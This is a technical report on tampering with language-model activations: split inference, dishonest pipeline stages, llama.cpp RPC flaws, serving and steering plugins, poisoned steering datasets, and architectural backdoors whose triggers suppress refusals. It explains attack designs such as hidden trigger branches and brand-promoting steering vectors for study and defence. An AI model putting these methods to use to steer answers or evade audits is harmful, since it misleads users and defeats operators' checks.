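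Checking the length of each vector would catch some attacks. The noise that worked on Llama-3.1-8B was about twice as long as the embeddings, so it would more than double the length of a typical vector. On Phi-4-mini, noise 39% as long as the embeddings was enough, and that would add only about 7% to a typical vector's length. For ordinary prompt embeddings, the server could apply a much stricter test and reject any vector that isn't an exact copy of a row in the embedding table, as every honest vector would be. But this test would block honest users of Protopia's product, who deliberately send vectors that match no token.

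Hidden states pose the same conflict between privacy and control. A server that had the device's layers could try to reconstruct the prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues did, and refuse any upload that no prompt could have produced. But Cunningham recommends giving each organisation privately fine-tuned local layers so that the cloud can't recover its text. Even without those layers' weights, a small decoder Cunningham trained on about 880 examples recovered 59% of tokens when the device ran the first two layers, and 35% when it ran the first eight. That might be enough for a filter to get the gist of an honest user's prompt, but the filter would be much less reliable against someone who chose the vectors to mislead it.

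Filtering the answer is more promising, because the filter doesn't depend on how the user produced it. The operator can check the text before returning it if the server runs the last layers, but not if the device runs them, because the cloud then never has the answer. Protopia's server encrypts each token as the model produces it, so the full answer never exists as readable text on the host. Customers could filter answers on their own side, which would help a company control its employees but would not help the operator control the company.

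Cryptography might preserve both privacy and control. In *ZORRO* (2025), a system for training a model split between clients and a server, each client proves, without revealing its data, that it followed the agreed procedure, and the others can exclude a client whose proof fails. A similar proof during inference could show that an upload came from running the approved layers on some text. This would limit the user to the attacks that ordinary prompts allow, though it would not show that the text was harmless. The device would have to produce a proof for the prompt and for every new token, which would add to a running time that is already mostly network delay.

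## Can other machines or the network alter activations in a divided model?

When a model is split across several machines, each machine can alter the hidden states it passes on, and so can anyone who controls an unprotected connection between them. The victim is the user, who sends an ordinary question and gets an answer that a stranger has influenced.

Each machine in the pipeline runs one stage, which is its share of the model's layers. Three kinds of attacker could interfere: someone on the network between stages, the operator of one stage, and an intruder who has broken into one of the machines. Encryption and authentication can stop the network attacker from altering the activations but not a dishonest operator, and they help against an intruder only by making the break-in harder.

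### What encryption and authentication stop

Suppose two machines each run half of Qwen3-8B, split after layer 18. An attacker who controls a router between them could intercept each message, add a steering vector prepared from the public weights to the layer 18 output, h₁₈, and forward the result. The second machine would then run layers 19 to 36 on the altered state as usual. vLLM does not protect this traffic by default.

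Encryption keeps an attacker from reading the hidden states, but it doesn't always prevent changes to them. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted message, so an attacker can corrupt a hidden state without being able to read it. Message authentication prevents this. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver discards any message whose tag doesn't match. TLS, the protocol that protects websites, both encrypts and authenticates messages. An attacker on the network path can still delay or drop them, which interrupts the service but doesn't change its answers.

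None of this constrains the operator of a stage. The operator's machine needs the activations in readable form to run its layers, and it holds a valid key for whatever it sends on. Authentication proves which machine sent a vector, but not that the machine computed it correctly. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, made one stage dishonest in a five-stage pipeline with authenticated links. The models' average success on test tasks, which had been between 71% and 98%, fell to about 3%. Knowing the sender's identity is mainly useful for excluding a machine after someone has caught it. The same is true when the user's device runs a few layers and a cloud provider runs the rest, since the provider then operates a stage.

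An intruder who takes over a stage's machine can do whatever its operator can. Encrypted links don't protect data in the machine's memory. Requiring a login for every service on the machine would keep many intruders out, but not those who have stolen a password or found a flaw in the code that runs before the login check.

An attacker who controls one machine can also take over others. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* covers a flaw in vLLM's older engine that let one machine on a cluster's network run code on others when tensor parallelism was spread over several machines. The developers chose not to fix it because the older engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, the newer one doesn't have the flaw, and they didn't expect many people to use the affected setup.

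### Pipelines run by strangers

In a company's own data centre, one organisation usually runs every stage, so a dishonest operator would have to be an insider. Volunteer networks such as Petals, an open-source system for running large models on other people's GPUs, don't have that protection. According to Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023), anyone can connect a GPU to the public network with two commands.

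Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, describe how a request travels:

1. The user's computer (the client) splits the prompt into tokens and looks up their embeddings, h₀.
2. The client finds a chain of servers that together hold all the layers. Each server holds several consecutive ones.
3. The hidden states pass through the servers in order. Each server receives the output of the one before it, runs its own layers, and keeps those layers' keys and values for the rest of the session.
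4. The client receives the final hidden states, computes the output scores and picks the next token. It then repeats the process for that token.

The system's first large model was BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. With its weights compressed to 8 bits, it needs 22 servers with 8 GB of graphics memory each. In one test, 14 machines belonging to individuals and university labs in Europe and North America ran it at about 0.8 tokens per second.

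The more servers a chain has, the more likely it is to include a dishonest one. If 5% of servers were dishonest and clients chose servers at random, a chain of 22 would include at least one dishonest server 68% of the time (1 − 0.95²²). Real clients prefer the fastest route, so an attacker with a good connection would probably get more traffic than they would if clients chose at random.

An attacker who runs one of the servers can only tamper with the activations it returns, because the prompt and the answer stay on the client as text. The attacker can edit the activations directly or run the server's layers with different weights. Whoever holds the last layers has the most direct control, because the client picks each token from that server's output. Since the models are open, that attacker could compute a final hidden state that makes almost any chosen token the most likely one. An attacker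 who holds earlier layers would have to make changes that still have the intended effect after the later layers process them.

The effects of tampering could also persist after the attacker's server leaves the chain. Petals clients keep a copy of the inputs they sent to each server. If a server disappears, the client sends those inputs to a replacement, which rebuilds the missing keys and values. This repairs the replaced stage, but servers further along would still hold keys and values they computed from the altered hidden states.

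Borzunov and colleagues, who developed Petals, wrote that some servers may return incorrect outputs, either to influence other people's results or, if Petals ever rewarded contributors, to collect rewards without doing the work. They suggested that servers could deposit points and lose them if a third party confirmed a wrong result, but acknowledged that users might still receive some wrong outputs. In an earlier version of the Petals introduction, the developers warned that servers could recover or maliciously modify users' data. They asked people not to send sensitive data over the public network and suggested using a private one run by people they trust. Servers in a private network have the same technical powers as public ones, so users still have to choose honest operators.

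The developers intended the public Petals network for research and academic use, and it is unclear how many people still use it. Kalavai's *Public Petals Swarm* explains how machines in Kalavai's own GPU pool can join. A model is available only while each of its blocks has at least one host, so users may have to wait for more volunteers. An attacker could therefore easily run a dishonest stage on Petals, but would probably gain little from it. Such attacks would matter more if businesses began to rely on similar networks. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions several companies building such platforms to meet demand for computing power.

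### The remote backend of llama.cpp

An intruder doesn't need to join a pipeline if one of its machines accepts commands from strangers. The remote backend of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, had this problem. The backend lets a main machine use the memory and processors of others. Each helper runs rpc-server, a program that performs calculations sent over the network (RPC stands for remote procedure call). Arm's *Configure the worker nodes*, a tutorial for setting this up on rented cloud machines, explains that a helper receives model parameters, tokens and hidden states.

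Rohlf (2025), in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, found several bugs in the server's code but thought its design was the greater weakness, because it had no authentication and no sandbox to contain a compromised server.

In April 2026, the US government's database of publicly known software flaws published NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* (2026), which describes a flaw in a llama.cpp server. The server failed to check the memory addresses in some messages, so anyone who could reach its port could read and write the process's memory without logging in, and then run their own commands. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in GitHub's *llama.cpp* (2026), the official record. The developers fixed it in release b8492.

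The flaw had existed for nearly two years, since the first version of the backend in May 2024, according to its GitHub security advisory, *GHSA-j8rj-fmpv-wcxw*. Fixes for two related flaws later that year left it in place. The person who found it demonstrated a complete attack on a test server in February 2026 and reported it to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports. CERT/CC closed the case, and the finder contacted the developers directly.

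In August 2026, the security company VulnCheck issued a record for another flaw, CVE-2026-39909. According to VulnCheck's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026), the server could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, which again let a stranger read and write memory and run commands. VulnCheck rated this attack as harder to carry out. The flaw had been public since 30 March, release b8585 fixes it, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) shows that the record's status changed to "rejected" on 2 September, with no public reason. The rejection makes this flaw weaker evidence than the April one, but doesn't by itself mean that the bug wasn't real.

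| Flaw in the remote backend | What a stranger who reached the port could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-42478 | Read memory | Fixed in 2024 |
| CVE-2024-42479 | Write memory | Fixed in 2024 |
| CVE-2026-34159 | Read and write memory, run commands | Fixed in release b8492 |
| CVE-2026-39909 | Read and write memory, run commands | Fixed in release b8585; record withdrawn |
| CVE-2026-86317 | Crash the server | Unfixed in Debian's packages |

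The last flaw in the table is less serious. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* lists both packaged versions as vulnerable and notes that the GitHub report closed automatically because nobody had responded to it. The table is probably incomplete, since Rohlf wrote in July 2025 that the developers had stopped issuing advisories for the server until they had more confidence in its security.

An intruder who can write to a helper's memory could alter its hidden states. The demonstration of the April flaw ended with a command running on the server and did not try to change a model's answer. Someone who can run commands also has simpler options, such as altering the helper's weights, which would have a more lasting effect. They might also prefer to steal data or use the processor for something else. But an intruder on a helper that never handles the finished text can change an answer only by altering the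 numbers on that helper or by also breaking into the main machine.

Following llama.cpp's own advice would prevent most of these attacks. The project describes the backend as a "fragile and insecure" proof of concept and tells users never to run it on an open network. The feature is off unless someone enables it when building the program, and by default the server accepts connections only from its own machine. For these reasons, the project's security policy doesn't count flaws in the backend as vulnerabilities. The person who found the April flaw objected that the backend exists to connect several machines and that people use it in production, but gave no example of production use. Users do have to change the default connection setting to get any benefit from the backend. Arm's tutorial has them set each helper to listen on all its network connections and use firewall rules to admit only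 trusted addresses. If those rules are correct, an attacker must first get into the private network.

Nobody seems to have published a count of remote backends exposed to the internet. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* describes a scan for llama.cpp on ports 8000 and 8080, which llama.cpp's web server uses, but the remote backend normally uses port 50052. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* mapped publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a different program for running models. Scans like these show that many people leave model servers open by mistake, but they don't show how many remote backends are open.

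### Why more is known about reading than writing

A machine in a pipeline can often reconstruct the user's prompt from the hidden states it receives. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) did so almost perfectly for several open models, even when the sender had added noise to the hidden states or shuffled them. *What Does the Server See?* tested ten models with up to 30 billion parameters and recovered between 92% and nearly 100% of the prompt's tokens on average. In Petals, the operator of the first stage hardly needs such methods, because h₀ consists of rows from a public embedding table.

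Studies of tampering in split or shared inference are much rarer. *What Does the Server See?* cites four earlier methods for reconstructing prompts, and its threat model explicitly forbids the server to alter anything. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* says that a participant might change activations to manipulate the text or read them to learn private information, but it studies only reading. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) is also about preventing reading.

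Researchers have studied reading activations more than altering them, probably because people often choose split inference to keep their prompts private, and a leak defeats that purpose. Reading is also simpler to study, because a researcher can record some hidden states and count how many tokens an algorithm recovers. So there is little direct evidence on how well an attacker who controls one stage could steer answers towards a chosen goal. The five-stage experiment by Shi and colleagues mostly made models stop before giving a useful answer, which a user would notice.

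Reading activations could also make tampering harder to notice. An operator who can reconstruct prompts could pass most requests through unchanged and alter only the answers on one subject, so routine tests of the pipeline would find nothing wrong.

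## What can an inference provider or a serving plugin do?

A company that hosts a whole model controls the weights, prompts and answers, so altering activations is rarely its easiest way to cheat. Suppose a provider wants its chatbot to recommend a certain soft drink. It could add a hidden instruction to every prompt, edit the answers before sending them, or fine-tune the model on advertisements, all of which are easier than working out which vector to add at which layer.

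A provider can also build a steering direction into the weights instead of applying it while the model runs. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes a way to do this so that the model stops refusing when a trigger appears in the prompt. Replacing the weights can be very quick. According to Licker and colleagues, Perplexity's production system copies the weights of a trillion-parameter model from training GPUs to inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds.

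Most plugins have the same easier options, because they can usually access text as well as activations. Altering activations makes sense mainly for attackers who must hide from the operator, or who control a component that never handles text.

### Hiding from the operator

Customers of a hosted model usually see only its answers, so a dishonest provider gains little by altering activations instead of the prompt. But a dishonest employee or an intruder has to get past the provider's own checks.

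One possible check is to compare a hash (a short fingerprint) of the weight file with the hash of the approved version. This check doesn't detect steering, which changes a model's hidden states as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *VERS* (2026) describes a hook (a function that runs at a chosen point in a program) that adds a vector to the hidden states inside vLLM. The hook stores only the vector and a schedule for applying it.

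An operator who hashed the installed software as well as the weight file could notice code added to alter activations. Checking the weight file doesn't protect the copy in memory, since an intruder could alter that copy after the check and restore it before the next one. Altering activations is therefore harder to detect than altering weights only if the operator often checks the weights in memory.

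Altering activations also has a limited advantage over adding an instruction when prompts are logged. If the server records the exact tokens that enter and leave the model, the record will include an added instruction but won't show that activations were altered. However, code inside the server could probably falsify the record. A log kept on a separate machine that receives the prompt before the server does would also miss an instruction that a plugin added later. In either case, an auditor who ran the logged prompts on a clean copy of the model might notice that the answers differed.

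### What providers have changed

The documented problems with hosted models are mostly cost-cutting and bugs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies model substitution, in which a provider bills for one model and secretly serves another. The provider might use a quantised copy, with weights rounded to save memory, or mix a cheaper model's answers with the real model's. It might also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

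Auditors can look for substitution by comparing a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the auditor typically generates 100 answers to the same prompt on the trusted copy, then uses that copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, the ranks collected over many prompts should be evenly spread.

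*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a provider substitutes only some answers. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of the requests, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of the 16 settings tested.

These figures measure how well the audit works, not how often providers cheat. In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights. Rounding, unusual settings or a bug could cause this, so the result doesn't show how many providers deliberately misled their customers.

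Karvonen and colleagues cite two other cases. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, compared how vendors' versions of the model used tools, and some were only 61–72% similar to its reference version. Anthropic disclosed a bug that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens for weeks. Answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected the choice of tokens after the model had computed its output scores, so it didn't directly alter activations.

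None of these cases shows anyone editing activations to steer an answer. Rounding the weights changes every activation slightly, but only as a side effect. A provider has a more direct reason to round the KV cache, since storing keys and values at lower precision saves memory. Karvonen and colleagues' method is meant to catch faults such as an undisclosed 8-bit cache, and it detected one on Llama 3.1 8B within a few thousand tokens. Such rounding might make the answers worse, but it wouldn't steer them towards a chosen goal.

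A text audit could also miss tampering limited to one subject, which would probably affect far fewer than 10% of requests. More thorough checks often need internal activations or records of the computation. Hosted services don't provide these, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

### How plugins get into the serving process

Installing a package can be enough to add code to a model server. vLLM finds plugins through entry points, a standard Python mechanism that lets an installed package offer functions for other programs to call. When the server starts, it looks for packages that register a general plugin and calls the function each one names. Hugging Face's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin* explains that this happens before the model loads. Its example is FlashHead, an add-on that used to need a custom container and now installs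 with one command.

The source code in vLLM's documentation shows that the server loads every general plugin it finds unless the operator supplies a list of allowed names. The loader compares only names, so it doesn't verify who wrote a plugin or whether its code has changed. An operator could install a plugin unknowingly, as a dependency of another package.

vLLM is stricter about endpoint plugins, which add web addresses to the server. vLLM loads none of these unless the operator names them, and it warns that a malicious one could take over an existing address and silently replace its behaviour. Such a plugin could change answers without touching the model at all.

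SGLang, another widely used serving program, gives general plugins similar freedom. They can run code before, after or around any function, or replace it. SGLang automatically loads every installed general plugin unless the operator restricts which ones load.

### Extensions that read or rewrite hidden states

Several legitimate extensions already give access to a model's hidden states while it serves users. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM plugin that can record or change internal states. A configuration file sets the layers, the steering vector and its strength, and individual requests can override them. The developers argue that this lets a provider correct a model's behaviour without taking it offline for retraining. They also expect people to share configuration files. This would give an attacker another kind of file to tamper with.

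vLLM-Lens goes further by accepting steering vectors inside the request itself. PyPI's *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* gives an example in which the request contains the vector, the layer, the strength and the token position. According to *vLLM-Lens*, the plugin picks these out of the request and sets up the hooks it needs. The tool is for interpretability research. If an operator installed it on a public server and let those fields through, any user could write to the hidden states of their own requests.

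*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) presents a prototype that runs several such extensions inside vLLM and switches them on or off for each request, with little loss of speed. Of the ten representative methods the paper lists, seven change the model's internal state and three only read it. The commercial examples it cites involve probes, which are small classifiers that read activations. Google uses them to detect misuse of Gemini, and Anthropic has tested them on production traffic. These examples show that large providers read activations in live services, but not that they routinely rewrite them.

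Speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation, also reads hidden states. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the predictions. The draft model in AWS's *Speculative Decoding (EAGLE3) in the vLLM Neuron Framework* takes three hidden states from different depths of the main model. A malicious draft model could receive these states and make bad predictions, but if the main model checks them correctly, they only slow the service down.

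vLLM reuses this route for a feature that exports hidden states. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that a dummy draft model places them in its own cache, and a connector then saves them to disk. A prompt of 8,000 tokens produces 268 MB of data if the operator exports four layers of Qwen3-8B. The feature doesn't write anything back into the model. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* gives the computer's temporary folder as the default location for the files, which may expose users' prompts if other programs can read that folder.

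| Extension | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook | Hidden states, queries and keys | Hidden states |
| vLLM-Lens | Hidden states | Hidden states, with vectors supplied in the request |
| OrigaMI prototype | Hidden states, attention weights and other internal values | The same kinds of internal state, except attention weights in the methods shown |
| EAGLE-3 draft model | Three hidden states per token | Nothing in the main model |
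| vLLM's hidden-state extraction | Hidden states of the prompt | Nothing |
| SGLang's model hooks | Outputs of chosen parts of the model | Possibly the same outputs |
| Cache-transfer connectors | Cached keys and values | The cache on the receiving machine |

The entry for SGLang's hooks is uncertain because SGLang's *Model Hooks* suggests using them for logging, debugging and exporting hidden states, but they are ordinary PyTorch hooks, which can replace the output they receive.

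### Steering files as a way in

An attacker who supplies only a steering vector can't access prompts or answers, so they can only alter activations. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight open-source tools that create or apply steering vectors. None verified files with digital signatures or hashes. Four could run code hidden in a file when loading it, and all eight let a plugin change the hidden states at any layer.

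To test the danger, the researchers built a plugin that made models refuse harmful requests more often but also promoted a brand. In simplified form, it changed a hidden state h as follows:

h′ = h + α · (g · v_brand + (1 − g) · v_refuse)

Here α sets the strength, v_brand promotes the brand and v_refuse encourages refusals. A small detector reads the hidden state and sets g to 1 for shopping questions and 0 otherwise, so the plugin applies only one of the two vectors at a time.

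On Llama-3.1-8B, the plugin raised the share of relevant questions whose answers mentioned Coca-Cola from 26.7% to 97.8%. Refusals of harmful requests also rose, from 84% to 98%, so a user who tested the advertised safety feature would have found that it worked. Across five models and six brands, mention rates were 62–100% with the plugin and 4–60% without it.

These results show that the plugin can get a brand into an answer, but not that it would change what anyone buys. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 45 questions per brand. Yan and colleagues ran the plugin in their own experiments and did not report finding a similar one in use.

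The full attack also requires running code in the user's program, not just supplying a harmless-looking list of numbers, because the plugin installs its detector when the program loads the file. An attacker who can run code there could add an advertisement to the prompt instead.

This objection doesn't apply to an ordinary steering vector used without the detector. When Yan and colleagues tested one for comparison, the model mentioned the brand in answer to 89% of questions, but it refused only 64% of harmful requests, so this version would be easier to notice. Some tools, including llama.cpp, load vectors as plain data that can't run code, but a malicious vector would still alter the hidden states.

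The attacker may not need to supply the vector. Users often compute their own from pairs of texts, one with a desired trait and one without, by subtracting the average hidden state of one group from that of the other. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes how an attacker could change a few words in a set of pairs for a harmless trait, such as writing in bullet points, and then publish the set. Each change shifts the average slightly, and together they turn the vector towards suppressing refusals.

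The victim then computes and installs the harmful vector without the attacker's help. Filters on later prompts and checks of the weights would miss it. However, the attacker uses gradients to choose the words, so the method best suits open models or closely related models. The victim must also choose to use the attacker's dataset.

Other interpretability components could carry a similar attack. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes hiding one in a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret. In *Steering in the Shadows*, Xu, Abaimov and colleagues (2025) also present activation attacks as a concern for supply chains and for models whose internals the attacker can access. They found that small, well-chosen changes to activations can grow as the model generates text, shifting its behaviour while its answers stay coherent.

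### How outsiders get code into a server

Software flaws can put an outsider in the same position as a plugin author. For example, a flaw in vLLM's cache-transfer service let attackers take control of a server by sending it crafted data. According to OSV, the developers meant operators to keep this service on a private network by setting its address. But the underlying PyTorch component listened on every network interface by default, so setting a private address did not keep the service private.

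Another flaw let a malicious model repository run code on a server even when the operator had explicitly forbidden such code. It affected two types of model from version 0.10.1 until version 0.18.0 fixed it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026). Two earlier fixes for related flaws had not removed it because they covered different parts of the program, according to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59*. The attack required the victim to load the attacker's repository.

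An attacker could also use vLLM's cache folders, which hold compiled code and other files. vLLM loads their contents without checking whether anyone has changed them, and some of the formats can run code. This matters if several users share a folder or if an operator copies one from an untrusted source.

Attackers could also use compromised packages. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. For several days, people who used pip to install the nightly test version of PyTorch on Linux received it automatically, because it had the same name as a genuine dependency. The package collected private keys and other files and sent them to the attacker. vLLM and SGLang both rely on PyTorch, although a production server would normally use a stable release.

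vLLM plugins usually come from PyPI or GitHub too. A reply on vLLM's forum, in *Community plugin library*, says that there is no official central library for endpoint plugins. An operator therefore has to judge each package and its author separately.

Outsiders could use the vLLM flaws to run code on a model server, and the malicious torchtriton package reached users of PyTorch, which vLLM runs on. Neither the vulnerability records nor the torchtriton case involves altered activations.

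## Can a downloaded model file alter its own activations?

A downloaded model can alter its own activations if the download contains instructions as well as weights. Researchers have built such models, which pass ordinary tests because the hidden instructions act only when a chosen word or phrase appears in the prompt. The malicious downloads that security companies have documented stole data or gave the attacker remote access to the computer, but didn't alter activations.

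The attacker here is the model's publisher or someone who tampers with the files before the victim downloads them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's servers, because the victim installs the altered model.

### What a download can contain besides weights

Some models have layers that standard software doesn't support, so their publishers supply Python code that defines those layers. Users of Transformers, a popular library for running models, allow this code to run by turning on an option called trust_remote_code. The code then has the same privileges as any other program they run. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of the 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. That is only 1.74%, but it includes well-known models such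 as DeepSeek-R1, so a request to run code isn't suspicious in itself.

A download may also contain program objects saved to a file, called serialized objects. Python's usual format for these is pickle. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call almost any function, so opening a malicious file can run the attacker's commands. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them.

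Other downloads include a computation graph, which lists the operations the model performs and how they connect. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common format for moving such graphs between programs. Its standard operations only process numbers, so a graph can't normally open files or contact the internet, but it does determine how the model computes every activation.

| Part of the download | When it acts | Can it alter activations during use? | Can it compromise the computer? |
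|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a data-only format | During use | Only through the values of the weights | Not by design |
| Custom Python code | At loading and during use | Yes | Yes |
| Pickle file | At loading | Only if it leaves something behind in the running program | Yes |
| ONNX graph | During use | Yes | Not normally |
| TensorFlow graph (SavedModel format) | At loading and during use | Yes | Yes, because it can include operations that run commands |

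A malicious pickle file could replace one of the functions that run the model and so affect later activations. However, as with the llama.cpp flaws, an attacker who can run commands has simpler options.

### How a hidden branch works

An architectural backdoor is hidden logic in a model's code or graph. Suppose a tiny model represents each token with three numbers, and the hidden state of the last token after layer 2 is h = (2, −1, 0.5). Suppose also that the model refuses a request when the second number is negative and complies when it is positive. The attacker adds three parts to the graph:

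- A detector reads the prompt and outputs T = 1 if the trigger is present and T = 0 if it isn't.
- A branch supplies a fixed steering vector, s = (0, 3, 0).
- A switch multiplies s by T and adds the result to the hidden state.

h′ = h + T · s

Without the trigger, h′ is still (2, −1, 0.5) and the model refuses, but the trigger changes h′ to (2, 2, 0.5), and the later layers produce an answer.

Ordinary tests don't reveal the change because the altered model computes exactly the same results as the original whenever T is 0. To detect it, a tester would have to include the trigger by luck, and Qwen3-8B's vocabulary allows about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ three-token phrases.

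Comparing the weights with the original model's doesn't reveal the tampering either, because none of them has changed. The steering vector still has to be stored somewhere. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) puts it in the graph as a constant, and *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) saves it alongside the weights as an extra entry. Listing everything in the file would show that entry, but checking only the original weights would miss it.

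Backdoors trained into a model's weights are easier to find by inspection than those built into its computation graph. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, without running the models. That method can't find a trigger that exists only in the graph.

### What researchers have made such models do

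Schulz and colleagues added a backdoor to the ONNX graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. When the prompt began with the trigger phrase, "ShadowLogic", the graph shifted the hidden states in a direction that suppresses refusals. The graph also stored a marker in the KV cache so that the shift continued for the rest of the answer.

Briglia and colleagues worked with models that handle both images and text, and put the backdoor in the Python code that defines the layers. They tried several goals, including making the models refuse harmless questions.

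| Study | Model | Trigger | Effect | Success rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | Phi-3 mini | "ShadowLogic" | Answers harmful requests (AdvBench) | 62%, compared with 0% for the original |
| Schulz and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | "ShadowLogic" | Answers harmful requests (AdvBench) | 70%, compared with 0% for the original |
| Briglia and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | "image" | Refuses harmless questions | 100% |
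| Briglia and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | "image" | Refuses harmless questions | 98.7% and 99.8% on two test sets |
| Briglia and colleagues | Both of these | "image" | Calls harmful images harmless | 100% |
| Briglia and colleagues | FLUX.1, an image generator | A Cyrillic letter that looks like "o" | Draws violent images from harmless captions | 91.4%, compared with 0% without the trigger |

With no trigger in the prompt, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA were as accurate as before. Schulz and colleagues give weaker evidence because they include no benchmark scores. They report that normal answers looked the same and that the model took 1.2% longer to respond.

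An attack with a high success rate can also make the model worse at its task. Briglia and colleagues steered BLIP, a model that searches for images matching a caption, so that searches for men returned more pictures of women. The share of searches with a woman in the top result rose from 15% to 65%, but the share that found the right picture first fell from 35% to 12%, a drop that a user would probably notice.

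Some of the triggers were also unrealistic. The word "image" is so common in questions about images that an ordinary test would probably set off the backdoor. The near-perfect scores show that the switch works reliably, but they don't measure whether a backdoor with this trigger would stay hidden. The Cyrillic letter is a better choice for an attacker because it looks normal and rarely appears in English text.

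A rare trigger is useful only to someone who can get it into the victim's prompts. For example, if a company downloads the altered model and offers it to the public, the attacker could use the service as a customer and type the trigger. A common trigger suits an attacker who wants to influence ordinary users. Briglia and colleagues made both vision-language models identify other makes of car as BMWs when the question included the word "car".

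Retraining the model may not remove the backdoor. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment by Langford and colleagues on an image classifier. After the researchers reset all the weights and retrained the model on clean data, the architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while a backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. Schulz and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoor would survive further training.

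Training a model to withstand altered activations would probably be a weak defence too, because the attacker can add the backdoor after that training, test it on the final model and make the steering vector as strong as necessary.

### Backdoors added by a compiler

An attacker can tamper with a model file even if its publisher is honest. Developers often use a compiler to turn a model's definition into a faster version for particular hardware, and an attacker who controls the compiler can add a hidden branch. ImpNet is a research attack that does this. A very specific pattern in the input triggers the branch, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't change. The source code and weights are clean, so the branch is visible only in the compiled model.

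Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the same problem for ordinary software in 1984. Taking over a trusted compiler is harder than uploading a bad model, but one compromised compiler could affect every model its users build.

A graph can also let one user's request affect another's. Servers often process several requests together in a batch, and Childress and colleagues cite work by Küchler and colleagues on graphs that copy or change information across the batch. Küchler and colleagues also found 269 published ONNX models that leaked information between requests because their developers had misused a standard operation. These leaks appear to have been accidental, but they show that people publish and use faulty graphs without noticing.

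### What malicious uploads have done

There is no reliable count of malicious models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, after a scan of 4.47 million model versions. But the company flags anything that could run code, whatever its purpose, so most of these issues may be harmless.

Malicious files seem to be rare among popular models. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe". The researchers examined all 21 by hand, along with 685 files that had no scan result, and found nothing malicious. They didn't examine the other 8,838 by hand. Siddiq and colleagues searched custom code for known signs of malware and found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories that had such code. Most matches were for a 3D file format, and the researchers found no clear evidence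 of malware.

In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described a real attack in which a fake copy of an OpenAI model came with a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. The fake model's page showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reported that this number was almost certainly inflated. Downloading the files did no harm unless the victim also ran the script.

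PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* covers two pickle-based models that gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner missed them because the attacker had compressed the files in an unusual format. Qin and colleagues collected 92 malicious pickle files, some made by researchers, to test scanners. They say the attacks in these files run commands, open network connections, change files or steal data.

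None of these accounts describes an upload that altered activations. The nearest thing to evidence is a set of scanner warnings about "architectural backdoors". Childress and colleagues call such findings the first confirmed examples in the wild at one point in their survey, but elsewhere they say that no public analysis has shown that the suspicious branches can be triggered, which is the safer reading.

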